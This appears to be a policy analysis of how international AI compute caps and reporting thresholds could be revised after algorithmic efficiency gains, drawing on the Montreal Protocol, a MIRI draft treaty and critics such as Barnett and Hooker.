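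The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, the plan limits hardware by holding growth in computing capacity to 4× a year, and it allows the United States the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips in 2032. A fivefold efficiency gain would make those chips as productive as 25 billion, an increase equal to about fourteen months of permitted growth. A hardware limit has no direct equivalent to dividing a training threshold by the gain. The governments could instead reduce the permitted growth or rely on the plan's efforts to slow algorithmic research.

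The best precedent for changing a treaty limit without new ratifications is the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Its member states can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a decision called an adjustment. They try to reach consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds all members, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018.

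The procedure is slow. The secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting, and the decision normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice of it. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* says the adjustments of November 1992 took effect on 22 September 1993, about ten months after the vote. The formal notice must therefore have taken about four months, although the treaty requires it "forthwith".

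Any member can request an extraordinary meeting, which goes ahead if a third of the members support it within six months. Calling an extraordinary meeting doesn't shorten the notice required for proposals.

| | MIRI draft | Earlier compute-cap proposal | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a change | The United States or China | No voting rule | Just over a third of voting members, or half of either group |
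| Time until it binds | Same day in an emergency, otherwise unspecified | Unspecified | Six months' notice, then normally at least six more |
| Emergency clause | Yes, for thirty days | None for thresholds | None for adjustments |
| Is lowering easier than raising? | Only for the first thirty days | Yes, in principle | No, the same vote applies |

A compute treaty could adopt the ozone treaty's binding vote without its long notice periods. The ozone treaty's members could outvote a large country without the risk that it would leave immediately, because a country could withdraw only after four years under the treaty's limits and a further year's notice. But the United States or China might never join a compute treaty on those terms, since the vote could restrict a technology that both regard as vital to their security.

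A more acceptable option would be to keep the vetoes and change what happens when the two governments disagree. The technical body's figure would take effect on day 90 unless both governments rejected it. Neither government could then protect its own developers' lead just by withholding consent. To make this easier to accept, the treaty could limit a cut made this way to one year, after which keeping it would require both governments' approval. Without such a rule, the old cap of 10^24 would return when the provisional one lapsed, and developers could again train models five times beyond the intended limit.

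### Runs under way and models already trained

With a cap this low, large clusters finish any lawful run within weeks, so most runs still in progress when the decision takes effect belong to small developers. Suppose a university group with 128 such chips started a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP a month before the trigger, using only old methods. By day 90, it has done about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the new cap, and has used about $740,000 of chip time at the price DeepSeek assumed.

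The draft by Scher and colleagues has no separate rule for such a run. A state that finds a run above the threshold must halt and report it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. The body should approve this one, because discovering a new method does not make a model trained with the old methods more dangerous.

The Montreal Protocol makes that distinction more precisely by limiting weighted quantities. A tonne of one common fire-fighting gas counts ten times as much as a tonne of the refrigerant CFC-11 because it destroys more ozone, and the members can adjust these weights. A compute treaty could similarly leave the cap at 10^24 operations and count each operation in a run with the new method as five. Developers using the new method would have to stop at 2 × 10^23 operations, and the university group could finish its run. This works only if inspectors can tell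 the methods apart. If they can't, the authority has to lower the cap for everyone and make exceptions for runs already under way.

Such exceptions encourage a rush to start before the deadline. The ozone treaty let some countries count unfinished factories, but only if construction or contracts predated the treaty's signing and national law had provided for the factories more than eight months before the signing. Countries also had to finish the factories by the end of 1990 and stay below a ceiling on consumption per person. An equivalent rule for compute would cover runs that developers had declared before the trigger, with a completion date and no increase in planned compute, so nobody could qualify by starting a run after hearing of the review.

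Finished models are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues mention the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the warships that countries had to scrap. Inspectors can watch a ship being broken up, but they can't confirm that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. The draft therefore lets people keep using models from before the agreement, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. It limits their further training to 10^23 FLOP.

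The ozone treaty makes a similar allowance for old equipment. Developing countries must stop producing certain refrigerants by 2030, but for ten more years they may make small amounts to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. For AI models, a small allowance for further training would let developers fix faults without turning an old model into a much stronger one. The reviewers would have to measure the new method's efficiency for further training separately. If it is also five times as efficient there, the allowance should fall to 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

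The draft doesn't specifically cover models that developers train with the new method before the authority cuts the threshold. In the example, the strongest of these would match a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP using the old methods. MIRI gives about the same figure for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and doesn't consider current models dangerous in the sense relevant to its treaty. The authority could therefore test the new models and leave them in use. If the gain were hundredfold instead, it would have to consider restricting access to the models and securing their parameters before anyone published them.

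### Undoing a mistaken cut

If later work shows that the gain was only 2×, the cap should have been 5 × 10^23, and the cut needlessly blocked every run between 2 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^23. By MIRI's estimate, those runs would have cost roughly $200,000 to $500,000 each.

Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could refuse to correct a cap that was set too low. The cap should be hard to relax, but the decision to relax it should depend on evidence. The day 75 decision could include conditions for its own reversal. For example, the cap could rise if two independent teams both measure an efficiency gain below 3×. The authority would then use the higher of the two estimates to set the new cap.

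The cut could make the error harder to find, because researchers may have to train a comparison model with 10^24 FLOP to measure the gain at the old threshold, and the new cap forbids that. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations and other activities it considers safe. The authority could use that power for supervised test runs and schedule one within six months of the cut, so that the correction doesn't depend on a developer asking for it.

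## When lowering the threshold stops working

The early review cut the example's cap to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Further efficiency gains would require further cuts, and each cut would extend the ban to smaller groups of chips. After enough cuts, inspectors would be looking for training runs that fit in a single server.

### Thresholds converted into chips

At 40% of its theoretical 16-bit speed, roughly what DeepSeek achieved with V3, an Nvidia H100 performs:

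0.4 × (989 × 10^12) × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day

The table uses this speed. Its chip price comes from Scher and colleagues, who put sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, and its rental rate is DeepSeek's figure of $2 per chip-hour.

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed for a 30-day run | Price of the chips | Rent for the run | Finding the cluster, according to Scher and colleagues |
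|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 98,000 | $3 billion | $140 million | Easy |
| 10^25 | 9,800 | $300 million | $14 million | Probably fairly easy |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | $30 million | $1.4 million | Unclear |
| 10^23 | 100 | $3 million | $140,000 | Perhaps quite difficult |
| 10^22 | 10, or 8 for five weeks | $300,000 | $14,000 | Harder still |

A developer willing to train for longer can use fewer chips. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that wouldn't have to be registered under the MIRI draft, could reach the new cap in about a year. If they run 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, they could reach it in about five months.

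Intelligence services can spot a data centre with 100,000 chips by its size and power consumption. For smaller clusters, governments would need sales records, compulsory declarations and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Measuring electricity use helps less at this scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

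Developers could also spread a run over several small clusters. At the speed assumed in this section, 61 clusters of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, and 12 could reach 2 × 10^23. Slow connections between the sites would somewhat raise the number of clusters needed. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. The last two measures would place more people under surveillance who have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

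Lower thresholds also affect more small developers and researchers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* says thresholds have the advantage of sparing small companies, universities and individual researchers, because frontier training costs millions of dollars. That advantage is gone at 10^22 FLOP, where a run costs $14,000. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 165 would exceed 10^25. A tenfold cut in the American thresholds would therefore roughly double the number of models above them. Further cuts would probably increase the number more steeply, since far more organisations can afford small runs.

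Compliance also adds proportionally more to the cost of small runs. If paperwork and inspections cost $50,000 per run, they would add less than 4% to the cost of a run at 10^24 FLOP and 36% at 10^23. At 10^22, they would cost three and a half times as much as the training.

With current methods, a cap probably becomes unenforceable between 10^23 and 10^22 FLOP. Lowering a cap that starts at 10^24 can therefore offset a total efficiency gain of 10× to 100×, and three successive fivefold gains would exceed that. Some proposals start lower. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and a single H100 reaches 10^21 in a month.

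### The argument that the window is closing

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that compute thresholds work only if training an advanced model requires a large, monitored cluster and any model developers can train below the threshold is safe. When an efficiency gain makes models below the threshold dangerous, the authority can lower it. But continued gains eventually let developers train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor, where lowering the threshold doesn't help. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably be infeasible by the time a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally wrong to try.

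How soon this happens depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs today, which nobody knows. Suppose it is 10^27 FLOP, and a consumer card runs at a fifth of the H100 speed used above. The card performs about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, so efficiency would have to improve 400,000-fold before one card could train the model in that time. That would take almost twelve years at 3× a year, but just over three at 60×.

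The calculation assumes that efficiency gains continue and work equally well in very small runs. The second assumption is doubtful because the transformer's advantage shrank at smaller scales in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. A consumer card may also lack the memory to train a capable model. If gains are smaller at small scale, lowering the threshold could keep working for much longer than the headline rates suggest.

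Barnett's definition of danger makes the window close sooner because it includes models that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, or could do so after modification. He also assumes that governments want strong assurance that nobody is cheating. He accepts that comprehensive monitoring matters less for laws based on liability or company reports, so his argument applies mainly to compute caps. He gives no date for the window closing and warns that governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it.

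### Buying time

Governments could delay this outcome by monitoring smaller clusters or by restricting research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues say the register might eventually have to cover clusters of more than eight H100s instead of sixteen. That would offset one doubling of efficiency, which takes less than eight months at 3× a year and about two months at 60×. Research restrictions could delay it longer because they slow efficiency growth. If they slowed progress from 3× to 1.5× a year, a cap that tracks efficiency would take more than eleven years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, instead of a little over four.

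Gaining those extra years would mean restricting research, which Scher and colleagues call controversial and normally a bad idea. They expect the limits to be somewhat broad within AI. Authorities would have to keep track of the people able to advance the frontier, estimated at thousands or tens of thousands, and interview them about their work. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not open classified programmes to inspectors. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, rules aimed at human researchers will achieve much less.

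Concentrating chips in monitored data centres is less burdensome. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips but could still use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. But if inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing, the draft requires the owners to switch them off, and everyone who relies on those chips loses the service. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. They reply that superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would be a greater danger. That argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect.

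Better hardware could reduce the need for inspectors, but it may come too late. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop chips that reliably count their own operations, and another 4 years to get them into wide enough use. By then, a cap cut threefold each year would be below 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting existing chips could take only one or two years if governments had already located them. Barnett therefore recommends starting now with cheaper steps, such as building location tracking into new chips and encouraging small buyers to rent computing instead of owning it.

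### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

Some critics object to fixed thresholds even where governments can enforce them. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for any fixed number to work. At the time, she led the research arm of Cohere, a language model developer. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned her essay into advice for policymakers.

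Her evidence includes a public leaderboard on which the top score for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She also notes that Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. Comparing parameters exaggerates the problem for compute thresholds, though, because developers now train small models on much more text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb, Falcon took about five times as much training compute as Llama 3, although it has more than 22 times as many parameters.

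Her criticism of how governments chose their numbers is stronger. The revoked American executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. One such model soon used six times that much compute without posing a clearly different risk. Developers could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds on the grounds that the frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That argument was good when GPT-4 was the leading model, but it is weaker after V3 and McCandlish's statement that some frontier Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

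Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute. Under a reporting law, this incentive is probably small compared with the tens of millions of dollars an efficient method can save on a large training run. Under a cap, it could be strong, because efficiency is one of the few lawful ways left to build a better model.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically every year to cover the top 5 to 10% of models, ranked on several measures of risk. The EU's poverty line works similarly. It is set at 60% of median income, so it rises with wages. After a sudden efficiency gain, this rule would probably cover a model like V3 because of its test scores, without anyone having to estimate the gain. But if the gain brought hundreds of models to a dangerous level, the rule would still cover only the top 5 to 10%.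 Developers could also dilute the ranking by releasing many weak models.

### Testing models or regulating developers

Capability tests don't need recalibrating after an efficiency gain, because they measure what a model can do, regardless of how much compute it took to train. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as a better proxy for risk than compute and says regulators should not use compute thresholds to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is what a compute cap does.

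The drawback of capability tests is that they can't be run until there is a model to test. DeepSeek released V3's parameters along with its test scores, so a test after release could not have stopped anyone from copying the model. Testing saved copies during the 54 days of training would have given earlier warning, but a regulator first has to know which runs to test. Al Ramiah and colleagues object that tests miss dangers nobody thought to look for, and Barnett says test scores are hard to translate into a level of risk. Heim and Koessler see capability tests as a supplement to compute thresholds, so they call it misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better.

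Legislators could also regulate every advanced model from any sufficiently large developer. A sudden efficiency gain would not exempt a large company from such a rule, so the Claude models that McCandlish described would be covered. But the rule might miss a newcomer like DeepSeek, whose 2024 revenue was presumably far below California's limit of $500 million. If SemiAnalysis was right that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips, a rule based on chip access would probably have covered it. But each efficiency gain reduces the number of chips that the next newcomer needs.

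The table applies these rules to the same event, a sudden efficiency gain that produces a model like V3.

| Rule | Does it need a new figure? | Would it cover the model? | Can it apply before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Top 5 to 10% of models | No | Probably | No |
| Capability tests | No | Yes, if the developer has to run them | No, but partly trained copies can be tested |
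| Duties on developers with high revenue | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Duties on developers with many chips | Eventually | Probably | Yes |

A reporting law would probably work best if it combined duties on large developers with capability tests for any other model near the frontier. The tests would catch a newcomer after release, which is late but still useful if the purpose is oversight. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous training can't rely on this combination, because an unknown developer could finish the model before anyone tested it.

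### Capability that training compute misses

Even an accurately revised training threshold can fail to limit what models can do, because developers can improve a finished model's answers by letting it generate more text before replying or by choosing the best of several attempts. These methods use inference compute (the computation spent on running a model), which doesn't count toward a training threshold. If they improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, they cancel the entire cut in the example. Barnett notes that running a model intensively enough to make it dangerous may require a large cluster, which inspectors under a treaty would already be monitoring.

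Distillation creates another gap. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* (Harned) describes a company that trains a teacher model above 10^25 FLOP, keeps it off the European market and uses it to train a model below the threshold that could be almost as capable. Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act partly closes this gap because it also allows regulators to identify high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and other technical methods. A treaty that limits only the compute of each training run lacks this second test. Its cap could limit new teacher models, but developers could still distill existing powerful models.

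### What a threshold can still do

After a tenfold efficiency gain, regulators can still use a reporting threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to identify the largest training runs before they begin, which they cannot do with capability tests. The threshold remains useful as long as the leading developers use their savings to train bigger models, as Amodei expected them to after V3. But regulators can no longer assume that a model below the threshold is less capable than the models that originally justified it.

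A compute cap can still restrain large companies after such a gain, and inspectors may barely be able to enforce it at 10^23 FLOP. After a hundredfold gain, the cap would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP, which eight chips can reach in about five weeks. The authority could still stop companies from training far above that level, but it could no longer keep the original capability from a small group that wanted to hide its training. Lowering the cap further would mostly burden people who obey it. To keep that capability out of reach, governments would have to restrict research or control how people use AI chips, including those in small clusters.
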